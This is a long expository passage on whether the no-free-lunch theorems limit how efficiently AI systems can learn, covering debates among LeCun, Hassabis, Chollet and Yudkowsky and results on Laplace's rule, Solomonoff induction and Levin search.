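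They disagreed about chess in the same way. LeCun said that humans are terrible at it because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They think it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if they were, the paper argues, a brain with finite memory, time and attention could handle only a tiny fraction of all problems. It suggests that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

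Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't show much about learning. A home computer from the 1980s is also approximately a Turing machine, and it learns nothing until someone writes a program for it. Being able to run any program is different from being able to find the right one from examples. Even a learner that always finds the right program eventually may take a long time. In the puzzle book, C and D both find the right rule for every sequence, but they need different amounts of data. Hassabis's point concerns what a learner could eventually learn and leaves open how efficiently it would learn it.

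The reply from Goldfeder and colleagues has the opposite weakness. It relies on counting functions, and that argument applies to every finite machine, so it can't show that the human brain is narrow compared with anything else that could exist.

Chess doesn't settle the matter either. LeCun says Carlsen loses to a computer because he can't search fast enough while playing. That is a limit on computation, and it doesn't show that he learns little from each game. The example also depends on whether a person's tools are part of the learner. A brain on its own searches badly, but people with computers wrote programs that beat every grandmaster. Chollet believes that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, which is a reason to include the tools. With tools included, many of the simple tasks that defeat an unaided person, such as matching pixels, no longer count as limits on the learner.

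### What the theorem supports

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable. They argue that definitions covering everything computable, such as Legg and Hutter's, are infeasible because no single algorithm works best for every problem. They consider definitions limited to human abilities inconsistent, because these call a limited set of abilities general. They also fault OpenAI's definition, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks.

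The theorem supports the claim that no learner is best on all conceivable tasks, but Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require this, so the theorem doesn't make it infeasible. Their definition adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. These unequal weights allow one agent to score higher than another. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that no system with finite resources could be strong across so many environments, but that objection is about resources and doesn't follow from the theorem.

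LeCun writes in *Learning Abstractions* that, according to the theorems, any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. Something like this follows if "small number" means a small share of all possible tasks. Suppose 100 unseen cases can each have one of two labels. Whatever a learner guesses, it gets at least 90 of them right on about 19 trillion of the possible labellings, which is roughly fifteen in every billion billion. This share is the same for every learner, but which labellings it includes depends on the learner's guesses. If one learner's 19 trillion include every labelling that people ever meet, that learner is a specialist by the theorems' standard and still succeeds at every task anyone gives it.

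The complaint about consistency is partly about the word "general". People usually treat generality as a matter of degree, and a general hospital doesn't have to treat every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that wording matters when it defines the goal of an entire field. They argue that the belief in human generality has led people to aim at imitating humans, and they consider that goal far too limited. LeCun says his disagreement is with the word "general". He has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, so he doesn't take the theorem to prevent AI from reaching human level.

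### Spreading finite energy over many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues then give a separate argument, which they call a different framing of the theorem. They say that a learner with finite energy will do better if it directs that energy towards a finite set of tasks than if it spreads it over infinitely many, because in the limit each task would get almost none.

Suppose a learner has 1,000 units of energy and that any task takes 100 units to learn from nothing. If a hundred tasks have nothing in common, a learner that divides its energy equally gives each task 10 units, a tenth of what it needs. A specialist learns its one task and has 900 units left. But suppose that 95 of the 100 units are spent learning things that all the tasks require, such as reading, arithmetic or how objects move. A learner has to learn those only once. All hundred tasks then take 95 + 100 × 5 = 595 units, and the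 full 1,000 would cover 181 tasks.

If the learning shared by all tasks takes s resources and the learning specific to each task takes d, then learning n tasks takes s + nd. As n grows, the average per task falls towards d. If d is above zero, finite resources eventually run out, so the argument holds for infinitely many tasks that each require something new. It fails when one piece of learning covers them all, as when a child who learns to add can then do infinitely many sums. For the finite list of tasks that people care about, whether the argument holds depends on how large s is compared with d.

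Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. But they worry about negative transfer, in which tasks compete for a network's limited capacity or pull its weights in conflicting directions, and performance gets worse. They say that a specialist can typically make larger gains than a system that must also cover "additional unrelated tasks". That is reasonable for unrelated tasks, but whether the tasks are unrelated is an empirical question, and the theorem doesn't bear on it.

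Their main evidence is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed and trained to predict protein structures, and which made dramatic gains at that task. They think an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. AlphaFold shows how well a specialist can perform, but the example includes no generalist with equal resources, so it can't show how much performance a broader system would have lost.

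Proponents of this view accept that a generalist might keep up with specialists if it specialises internally, for example by routing each input to a subset of its weights. They take existing models that do this as evidence that sharing all weights across inputs doesn't work. But these models usually share other parts of the network across all inputs, so they are also evidence for sharing. And if every successful generalist is treated as a collection of hidden specialists, no experiment could count against the view.

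LeCun's hopes for AI in science depend on tasks having a large part in common. In *Learning Abstractions* he says that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, and he hopes for a generic model that learns from a lot of data from many sources and that scientists can then adjust to an experiment with little data of its own. In the example above, that means using 95 units once and 5 more for each new task. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise recommend learning generic knowledge from unlabelled data before specialising. The result could still be a family of specialists, as they want, but each would need few additional units because of what it shares with the others.

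A better argument for specialisation concerns computation, which the no-free-lunch theorems don't count. LeCun recalls the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. They believed they could solve any problem by searching if they could check proposed solutions, but had not realised that the search usually takes too long. For example, finding the shortest round trip through 20 cities by trying every route means comparing about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and the number grows faster than exponentially as cities are added. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that many planning problems are also intractable in the worst case, and that an agent can avoid the worst cases by restricting the environments and goals it handles.

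For example, if all the cities lie on a circle, the shortest trip goes round it and no search is necessary. A program can use this shortcut without being limited to circles, by checking whether the cities lie on a circle and searching when they don't. It then does nearly as well on circles as a program that handles nothing else, since the check is quick. Adding special cases slows the program down only if there are so many that checking for them takes longer than the shortcuts save.

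### What this means for ceilings

If every learner is a specialist, each task or set of tasks has its own ceiling on learning efficiency, rather than a single ceiling for all learning. Part of this holds even without the argument about finite energy. Any learner that reaches a stated performance on every task in a set also reaches it on each task separately, so the minimum needed for one task can't be greater than the minimum for the whole set. The best narrow system is therefore always at least as efficient on its own task as the best broad one.

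A specialised learner's advantage over a general one depends on how much the tasks have in common. In the example, learning one task takes 100 units. Learning all hundred takes 10,000 units, or 100 times as many, if the tasks share nothing. It takes 595, or about six times as many, if 95 of each task's 100 units are common to all of them.

Chollet's conclusion about an intelligence explosion doesn't follow from specialisation alone. An explosion requires an AI that is extremely good at one thing, improving AI software, and the view allows a specialist to surpass people in its own field. Such an AI could then build specialists for other jobs, each with its own ceiling. Specialisation would slow this process if every new system had to be trained from scratch on its own data, but much less if most of the learning carried over. Chollet also argues that the environment, not the brain, is the bottleneck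 on human intelligence, and this argument doesn't rely on the theorem.

Goldfeder and colleagues still want a measure of progress. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, because a checklist of skills would never be complete. They describe this as close to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but reject his use of humans as the benchmark.

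Speed of adaptation is a form of learning efficiency, so measuring it requires deciding which tasks to include and how much each counts. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the measure to tasks with utility but don't define utility. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates and say the choice makes little difference to their argument. But the choice can greatly affect the measurement, just as the mix of sequences in the puzzle book determines whether C or D needs fewer examples.

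## The view that the structure of the real world makes the theorems irrelevant

The no-free-lunch theorems average over every conceivable task, but only some of these tasks occur in the real world. For example, a kind of mushroom that was poisonous last year is nearly always poisonous this year. Many researchers therefore think that a learner only has to suit a world with such regularities, and that theorems about all conceivable worlds put no useful limit on it.

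Yudkowsky defended this position in the reply to Chollet that MIRI published, and had sketched it earlier in *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, a short page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI. He compares the theorems to the claim that for every universe in which some action earns you $5, there is another in which the same action costs you $5. Nobody can make a net gain across all these universes. But people live in only one, which Yudkowsky calls "low-entropy" because it is far more ordered and predictable than a universe whose atoms landed at random.

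The page applies the same reasoning to other impossibility results. In theory, finding the lowest-energy shape of a protein is so hard that no known method does it quickly in every case. Living things get by with proteins that reliably fold into some particular shape, even if it isn't the lowest-energy one. Yudkowsky grants that some impossibility results do constrain this universe, such as the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines. A theorem is relevant only if its premises hold here, and he thinks the no-free-lunch premise that every task has equal weight does not.

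The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was blunter in *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017. He called the theorem trivial because it only rules out beating brute-force search on random problems, and said that citing it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He found valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay, but thought Chollet's certainty was about as unwarranted as that of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who expects machines to overtake people. Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, agreed with parts of the essay. He didn't discuss the theorem, but disputed Chollet's claim that science advances at a linear rate. Barak thinks it accelerates, because each discovery supplies tools for the next.

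Later restatements mostly simplify the argument. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that inventing technology is nothing like guessing the outputs of a random function, and that the theorem would permit a single AI equivalent to a civilisation of researchers thinking a thousand times faster than people. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, adds that artificial general intelligence only has to work in our universe.

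Arbital also argues that a human brain is a physical system, so if the theorem ruled out machine intelligence in general, it would also rule out human intelligence. This refutes the claim that nothing can be as intelligent as a person, but it doesn't address Chollet's claim that people are specialists. Yudkowsky replies that people are far less specialised than octopuses. He argues that humans can function on the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for, because the Moon resembles the Earth at a deep enough level. An electron has the same charge there, and past experience is still a guide. Chollet could reply that it took a civilisation to get anyone to the Moon, but that would only mean that the general learner is the civilisation rather than the individual.

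### A thousand coin flips

Yudkowsky explains what generality means with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next result in a series of yes-or-no events. If a coin may be biased and every chance of heads from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. That probability is ½ before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails.

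Predictors can be compared by their total loss, which increases by log₂(1/p) bits whenever a predictor gave probability p to the result that occurred. The loss is one bit if p was 50%, two bits if it was 25%, and zero if it was 100%. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 50% therefore has a total loss of exactly 1,000 bits on any sequence of 1,000 coin flips.

The probability that Laplace's rule gives a sequence of flips is the product of the probabilities it gives each flip in turn. For heads, heads, tails, the product is ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = 1/12, and the other two orders of two heads and a tail also give 1/12. In general, a sequence of n flips with h heads gets a probability of 1/[(n + 1) · C(n, h)], where C(n, h) is the number of ways to arrange h heads among n flips. The total log loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, log₂(n + 1) + log₂ C(n, h).

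For 1,000 flips, log₂ 1,001 is 9.97. With 500 heads, log₂ C(1000, 500) is 994.69, so the rule's loss is 1,004.66 bits, about 5 more than always predicting 50%. With 730 heads, log₂ C(1000, 730) is 836.33, so the rule's loss is 846.30 bits, about 154 less than always predicting 50%. The table also includes a predictor that always predicts 73%, and a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time.

| Predictor | Cost with 500 heads | Cost with 730 heads | Cost with 70 heads |
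|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% | 1,172 | 841 | 1,789 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,005 | 846 | 372 |

Over 1,000 flips, the total log loss of Laplace's rule is at most 4.7 bits higher than that of always predicting 50%, because its loss grows with C(1000, h), which is largest at 500 heads. If all the flips are heads, its loss is 990 bits lower. But it does better than the 50% predictor on only about one in a hundred of the possible sequences, those with at most 459 heads or at least 541.

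If every sequence were equally likely, the rule would lose 3.9 bits on average, and it would be better not to learn. (Under equal weighting, learners tie when answers are scored as right or wrong, but not when they are scored in bits.) If one run in forty came from a 73% coin instead, and the rest from fair coins, the rule would roughly break even, and if a larger share came from the biased coin, it would gain bits on average. Yudkowsky concludes that "it may not be a free lunch, but it's not all that expensive".

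### From narrow predictors to general ones

Yudkowsky's reply ranks four predictors from narrow to general. The narrowest always predicts 73%, and does as well as possible if the coin has that bias. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin and also adapts to other biases. A person can also notice an order that the rule ignores. If the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, and its total log loss over 999 flips is 922 bits. Someone who guesses for the first dozen flips, then gives 99% to the pattern continuing, has a total loss of about 26 bits. The most general predictor is Solomonoff induction, which considers every pattern a computer program could generate and favours short programs. Nobody can run it, because it needs unlimited computation.

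One predictor is more general than another, in this sense, if it does nearly as well wherever the other does well and much better in some other situations the world is likely to produce. Laplace's rule is 5 bits behind the 73% predictor on the 73% coin and about 1,400 bits ahead on the 7% coin. Part of this comparison is pure mathematics, since on any sequence of n flips the rule is at most log₂(n + 1) bits behind the best fixed percentage, which is about 10 bits for a thousand flips and 20 for a million.

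Yudkowsky's ranking of humans above Laplace's rule is less secure. People lose count and see patterns in random sequences, so a person may well do worse than the rule on a biased coin. He calls the ordering informal, and it holds more clearly for the range of patterns each predictor can eventually learn than for how well each predicts while learning.

He uses the same example to reply to Chollet about the baby's brain in an octopus's body. The brain's expectations about its body might be like the predictor that always predicts 73% and so can never learn. Or they might be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails. This rule also starts at 73%, but its prediction falls to 13% after 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, and to just under 8% after 10,000. A bias of this second kind slows learning in an unfamiliar body without preventing it. Yudkowsky doubts that it matters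 much which kind a baby has, because people can use general reasoning to learn to drive cars and fly planes.

He also cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself and within three days played far better than any human. Yudkowsky sees no sharp break between Laplace's rule, AlphaGo Zero and a person, with each handling a broader class of problems than the last. He sees no strong reason why a program couldn't surpass humanity at scientific reasoning as one did at Go. AlphaGo Zero is better evidence of what a learner can eventually achieve than of how many examples it needs. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as many practice games as its computing power allows, whereas a biologist has to wait for each experiment.

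### Which structure?

The alternating sequence heads, tails, heads, tails is highly structured, but Laplace's rule has a log loss of 1,005 bits on 1,000 flips of it, the same as on a patternless run with 500 heads. A learner that always gives 90% probability to the last result repeating has a log loss of about 3,320 bits, more than three times the loss from always predicting 50%. So a learner can do badly in a structured world if its bias doesn't match the structure. Wolpert made this point with his average over all priors, and he repeats it in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021).

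One reply is that a learner can be designed to handle many kinds of structure without knowing in advance which one is present. Suppose it starts with 1,024 candidate predictors, including Laplace's rule, gives them equal weight, and then shifts weight towards those that have predicted well. Its total log loss is at most 10 bits more than the best candidate's, because the probability it gives any sequence is at least 1/1,024 of the probability that candidate gives. If the alternating pattern is on the list, the learner's loss on that sequence is about 10 bits instead of 1,000. Each doubling of the list adds one bit to the bound. A learner that gave equal weight to all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences would lose 1,000 bits, the same as random guessing, which is the situation in the averaging theorem. Wolpert's objection still applies to the choice of list, but a long list is much less likely to leave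 out whatever structure there is.

Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, describes some of this structure, three features of the laws of physics that make them learnable. Without these features, any group among 1,000 particles might interact in its own way. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible groups, and measuring the strength of every interaction would take about as many experiments as anyone could ever perform. The laws would then be a list of results that could not predict new ones.

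Real physical laws involve only a few particles at a time, a property Roberts calls sparsity. If 1,000 particles interact only in pairs, there are 499,500 interactions to measure. The laws are also local, so if the particles sit in a three-dimensional grid and affect only their neighbours, there are about 3,000. And the laws are the same everywhere, which leaves three numbers to measure, one for each direction in the grid. Those three numbers are enough to predict the results of all the other experiments.

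Simple laws don't guarantee simple learning problems, though. Coin flips obey the same physics as everything else, and a good cipher is a short program whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Roberts thinks that the labels people care about, such as "cat", do reflect the properties of the images, because objects consist of parts and similar objects have similar parts. But he regards the bias of neural networks as largely unexplained, since many of them can memorise random labels and yet generalise well when the labels are meaningful.

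Physics also offers an argument against the assumption behind Laplace's rule that every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely before the first flip. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz favours this weighting, but Wolpert objects that statistical physics instead gives equal weight to every pattern of individual outcomes. If 1,000 atomic magnets point up or down without influencing each other, and every pattern is equally likely, there is a 99.9% chance that between 450 and 550 point up. Under Laplace's assumption, the chance is about 10%. Wolpert says that thousands of experiments support the physicists' weighting.

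This is a good reason not to treat Laplace's weighting as correct for everything. It weakens Yudkowsky's argument much less, because that argument doesn't need the assumption to be right. Someone who used Laplace's rule to predict the magnets would have at most 4.7 bits of extra loss.

### Hume's problem

The obvious way to find out which structure the world has is to observe it, which requires assuming that the future will resemble the past. For example, a learner expects the next electron to have the same charge as every electron measured so far. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that no one can justify this assumption without circular reasoning. It is logically possible for nature's regularities to change tomorrow, and replying that they have never changed before already assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

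Wolpert gives a mathematical example that leads to the same difficulty. Cross-validation chooses the learner with the best record. Suppose one learner expects every new mushroom to have the most common label so far, and another expects the opposite label. A forager who has gathered mushrooms only near the village, where all of them are edible, will choose the first learner by cross-validation. If all the mushrooms in the next valley are poisonous, which the forager's data can't rule out, that learner will be wrong about every one of them. Anti-cross-validation, which chooses the learner with the worst record, would have picked the one that gets them all right.

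Schurz claims to have solved Hume's problem with "meta-induction", a strategy of following other predictors in proportion to their past success. In the long run, it does almost as well as the best of those predictors on every possible sequence, including ones in which past patterns stop holding. Wolpert accepts that such guarantees exist, but points out that the strategy is still right only half the time when averaged over all sequences, because in many of them none of the available predictors does well. He also says that on the usual theory of rational choice, a guarantee of never falling far behind the best predictor gives no reason to prefer a strategy, since what counts is its expected performance. He considers the guarantees weak for real science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch.

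Laplace's rule is guaranteed to stay within 10 bits of the best fixed percentage in any universe, but the best fixed percentage may still predict poorly. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have answered Hume. He is thankful that we don't live in a universe that avoids structure, and says a person would stop functioning if the future had no describable relation to the past.

So his position rests on a premise that nobody can prove, as Wolpert rightly points out. But those who predict limits on AI need the same premise. Chollet's evidence includes the narrow AI programs of 2017 and the record of scientific progress, and none of it would be relevant to future AI if the past were no guide to the future. Once both sides accept the premise, Hume's problem no longer matters to their argument about AI, and they are left disagreeing about which regularities exist and how well a given learner can exploit them.

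### Why this doesn't establish a universal ceiling

Yudkowsky's reply needs only the claim that the theorem does not limit AI, which is much weaker than the claim that all learning has a single ceiling. He agrees that a learner with broad expectations needs some experience before it can solve a particular problem, but argues that this doesn't mean it needs a lot. He asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body. Neither his argument nor Chollet's gives a figure for the minimum experience.

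The minimum amount of data a learner needs can differ greatly between two orderly worlds. For example, the task might be to estimate a coin's chance of heads with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of at most one percentage point. In a world where every coin lands heads 73% of the time, the best learner needs no flips, because it can have the answer built in. In a world where each coin has its own fixed bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, every learner needs at least 1,665 flips to reach that accuracy, averaged over the coins. In this second world, the smallest average squared error after n flips is 1/[6(n + 2)], which Laplace's rule achieves. Neither world resembles the patternless one in the averaging theorem, so the theorem is equally irrelevant to both.

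Someone could therefore accept all of Yudkowsky's reply and still think that today's methods are close to the minimum for the tasks people care about, or that they are thirteen orders of magnitude away from it. Getting a single figure would require a reason to choose one particular weighting of the possible orderly worlds. The main candidate favours worlds with short descriptions and is the weighting behind Solomonoff induction, which is at the top of his ordering.

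## The view that a universal learner sets one standard for all computable tasks

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed Solomonoff induction, the predictor that Yudkowsky put at the top of his ordering. Its defenders think its preference for short descriptions settles how to weight the possible worlds, because a learner with that bias predicts almost as well as possible on any sequence a computer could generate. If they are right, one ideal learner sets the standard for all computable tasks, even though the no-free-lunch theorems are true.

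### Combining specialists

The learner that gave 1,024 candidate predictors equal weight lost at most 10 bits more than the best of them. The weights can also be unequal, as long as they add up to at most 1. The learner's probability for a sequence is the weighted sum of the predictors' probabilities. If one predictor has weight w, this sum is at least w times that predictor's probability, because the other terms can't be negative. The learner's total log loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that predictor's.

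If a specialist has half the weight, for example, the universal learner's total log loss is at most one bit more than the specialist's. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the data, so it is the same for a hundred coin flips as for a trillion.

The learner predicts one result at a time. After each result, it multiplies each specialist's weight by the probability that specialist gave to that result, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. If one specialist always gives heads a 73% probability, another always gives it 7%, and they start with equal weights, a single head moves the weights to 91% and 9%.

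An infinite list of specialists can't have equal positive weights, because their sum would be infinite, so the weights have to shrink along the list. If they are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, the penalty for the millionth specialist is a million bits. Weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) also add up to 1, and they reduce that penalty to about 40 bits. Either way, specialists nearer the top of the list have smaller penalties, so the order of the list is an inductive bias.

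### Every pattern a program can generate

Solomonoff's universal prior includes every probability distribution over sequences that a program can compute. It gives each distribution ν a weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the distribution's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so simpler distributions get more weight. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, traces this prior to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data and to Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest.

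The weights add up to at most 1 if no valid program is the beginning of another. A program's weight is the probability of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so a 20-bit program has weight 2⁻²⁰. No run of tosses can produce two different valid programs, so these probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

The predictor can also be defined, up to a constant factor, as giving each sequence the probability that a universal computer prints it when its program is random bits. Hutter points out that the no-free-lunch theorems also start from a uniform distribution, but here a computer turns the random bits into data. If the random bits were themselves the data, a million zeros would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If a 100-bit program prints zeros forever, the universal prior gives them at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

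### How many mistakes it makes

If the sequence follows a definite rule, the mixture bound limits the learner's total log loss to K, the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to that loss, because the learner gave the correct bit a probability of at most ½. So the learner makes at most 100 wrong guesses on a sequence with a 100-bit program, however long the sequence continues.

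Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for sequences generated by a random source μ, such as a coin with a particular bias. The learner's error at each step is the squared difference between its probability for the next bit and the true probability. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives K(μ) ln 2 / 2 as an upper bound on the expected sum of these errors over an infinite sequence.

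The proof uses the mixture bound again. The learner's expected log loss exceeds that of someone who knows μ by at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural logarithms. By a standard inequality, the squared gap between two probabilities is at most half the expected extra loss from using the wrong one. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the expected sum of the squared gaps is therefore at most 34.7. This means the learner's forecast is off by more than ten percentage points at most 3,466 times on average, even in an infinite sequence.

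Laplace's rule has no such guarantee. Its extra loss on a biased coin keeps growing, though slowly. Hutter also shows that the rule can never assign a high probability to a general law. After 1,000 black ravens and no others, it gives a probability of only about 0.1% that the next million will all be black. The universal learner comes to assign this a probability near 1, because "every raven is black" has a short program and so starts with a positive weight.

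The universal learner's simplicity bias also has odd effects. After a long run of black ravens, it gives a higher probability to an exception at raven number 2²⁰ than at a typical number of similar size, because a short program can specify 2²⁰. Hutter replies that unusual events do sometimes fall on simple numbers, as when programmers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000. He adds that the total probability the learner gives to such exceptions is limited.

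No learner can do much better than these bounds on every task. For example, any learner averages at least 50 wrong guesses over the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences that consist of 100 arbitrary bits followed by zeros. Each sequence has a program of little more than 100 bits, so the universal learner makes at most slightly more than 100 wrong guesses on any of them. Hutter concludes more generally that, for most sources, learners can't avoid making a number of errors proportional to the source's complexity.

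The best argument for a universal standard is that no learner can outperform the universal learner by much on most tasks of a given complexity, although a specialist can outperform it on a task the specialist already favours. The number of mistakes still varies from task to task, so the standard is a single learner rather than a fixed amount of data.

For a single task, the bound on total errors can greatly overstate how much learning remains. Hutter imagines a sequence that repeats one picture with a complexity of about a million bits. The total bound allows a million errors, but after seeing the picture once, the learner only needs to notice the repetition, and a bound on future errors is a small constant. After some experience, the remaining learning depends on the length of the shortest description given that experience.

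### Learning labels instead of sequences

Solomonoff induction gets feedback after every guess, but the mushroom forager has to label the unseen kinds using only the examples, as in the averaging theorem. Lattimore and Hutter replace that theorem's uniform weighting with a version of the universal prior, which gives more weight to labellings with short descriptions.

With this weighting, they prove that some learner does better than chance. Suppose a learner has seen all but ten of a huge number of mushroom kinds, and every one was edible. In one of the 1,024 labellings still possible, every kind is edible. The program for "everything is edible" doesn't get longer as the number of kinds grows, so that labelling keeps at least a fixed share of the weight. Programs for the other 1,023 have to specify which kinds are exceptions, so the weight of those labellings shrinks towards zero. If the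 number of kinds is large enough, a learner that guesses "edible" therefore does better than chance in this case. In every other case, it can give whichever constant answer has the lower expected error, which is never worse than chance.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it shows only that the average error is below a half. Their stronger result is about a specific classifier, which finds the simplest labelling of all the cases that agrees with the examples and uses it to label the remaining cases. They measure simplicity given the list of cases, so "red mushrooms are poisonous" counts as simple even if the list is long and messy.

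The training examples must be spread out. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's illustrations, the cases are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and the label is the first digit. If a classifier is trained on the first eight strings, every label it sees is zero, so the simplest labelling is probably "always zero", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If the training strings are chosen by coin toss, it will very probably find the right rule. Lattimore and Hutter concede that these strings are so short that the choice of programming language could change the result, but they expect this problem to disappear with more than about a thousand cases.

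When a small share θ of n cases is chosen by coin tosses and labelled, and the list of cases is simple, the classifier's error rate on the rest is provably at most roughly 2K/(nθ), where K is the complexity of the true labelling and nθ is the number of examples. The proof compares the true labelling with the classifier's. Both have short descriptions, and none of the examples is a case where they differ. If they differed on many cases, the record of which cases the coin tosses chose could therefore be compressed. A random record can't be compressed much, so the two labellings can't differ on many cases.

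Suppose there are a million kinds of mushroom, 1% of them are labelled, and the true rule has a complexity of 100 bits. Without its constants, the full formula gives an error rate of at most 1.4%. Lattimore and Hutter put the constants at about 100 to 500 bits, and at 500 bits the bound is about 9%. With only 100 labelled kinds, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

The averaging theorem still applies to this classifier, but Lattimore and Hutter don't think it matters how a learner does on the patternless labellings that dominate the average.

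### A universal learner with a time limit

No program can find the simplest labelling in every case, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, describes a learner that is an ordinary program. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source, and it needs a time limit for training, such as n² steps for n examples. It then works as follows:

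1. List all possible programs in order of length, and take the first log n of them.
2. Run each one on 99% of the examples, stopping it when it reaches the time limit.
3. Test each resulting predictor on the remaining 1%.
4. Keep the predictor with the fewest errors.

With a million examples, the learner tries 13 programs (using natural logarithms), trains each on 990,000 examples and tests it on the other 10,000. Nakkiran proves that its expected error is at most 2.6 percentage points above that of the best of the 13 programs trained on 990,000 examples. This bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples and is below a tenth of a percentage point at a billion examples.

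Suppose some learner within the time limit has an error rate that falls as a power law, Cn^(−α). If α is less than ½, the penalty eventually becomes negligible beside this error, and Nakkiran's learner has the same exponent and almost the same constant, at most about 1.01C. Its running time exceeds the limit only by a factor that grows like a power of log n. This holds for every source, and the learner needs no information about which source it is given. If the best learner's error falls faster than 1/√n, the guarantee is weaker because errors in the test step dominate.

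This doesn't contradict the worst-case theorem, in which the bad task can change with the number of examples. For a fixed task and competing program, the universal learner matches the competitor once it has enough examples. Nakkiran also compares the universal learner only with other programs, not with arbitrary functions.

"Large enough" is an extreme requirement. The learner tries the k-th program only when n, the number of examples, reaches about eᵏ, so it needs about 10⁴³⁴ examples to try the thousandth program, which is still very short. There are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 strings shorter than 100 bits, so a 100-bit program is at least number 2¹⁰⁰ in the list, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The number of examples needed to reach it has more than 10²⁹ digits. Nakkiran lists the exact weights of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, among the programs his learner would eventually try, and he says the method is useless in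 practice.

The delay comes more from the limit on computation than from a shortage of data. About 380,000 test examples are enough to measure the error of every training program of up to 100 bits to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of programs. The harder part is running all the programs, of which there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

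Nakkiran's conclusion is useful for measuring progress in AI. If a simple construction already has the best possible long-run rate, then researchers who design better learners can't be improving that rate. They improve performance at the amounts of data and computation that people have.

### The cost in computation

Nakkiran adapted his method from Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. The search runs all programs side by side, gives each program of length l a 2⁻ˡ share of the time, and stops when one of them produces a correct solution. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the limit on the search's running time as 2ˡ · t, where l is the length of the fastest program and t is the time needed to run it and verify its answer.

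The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so in the theory of computation it counts as a constant. If the best program is 20 bits long and takes a millisecond, the search takes at most about 17 minutes. If it is 100 bits long, the limit is about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, or roughly three billion times the age of the universe.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a method whose running time is at most five times that of the fastest program, plus extra terms. The method searches for programs, proofs that they are correct, and bounds on their running time. Chedid's formula for the extra terms contains the same kind of exponential. One term multiplies the time to calculate the running-time bound by 40 · 2^(l + m), where l is the length of the program and m is the length of the program that calculates the bound. If both are 100 bits,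 that factor is about 6 × 10⁶¹.

Some problems have no fastest program for the search to match. In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that, for some computable functions, any program can be sped up enormously. For one such function, any program that takes t steps can be replaced by one that takes at most log t steps on all but finitely many inputs. The new program can be replaced in the same way, and so on forever. Hutter's method avoids this problem by considering only programs with a proof of correctness.

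For these functions, each input has a minimum number of steps, but no single program comes close to the minimum on every input, so there is no universal limit on computing efficiency. Blum constructed the functions for his proof, and the theorem gives no reason to think that recognising images or predicting text has this property.

### The choice of reference machine

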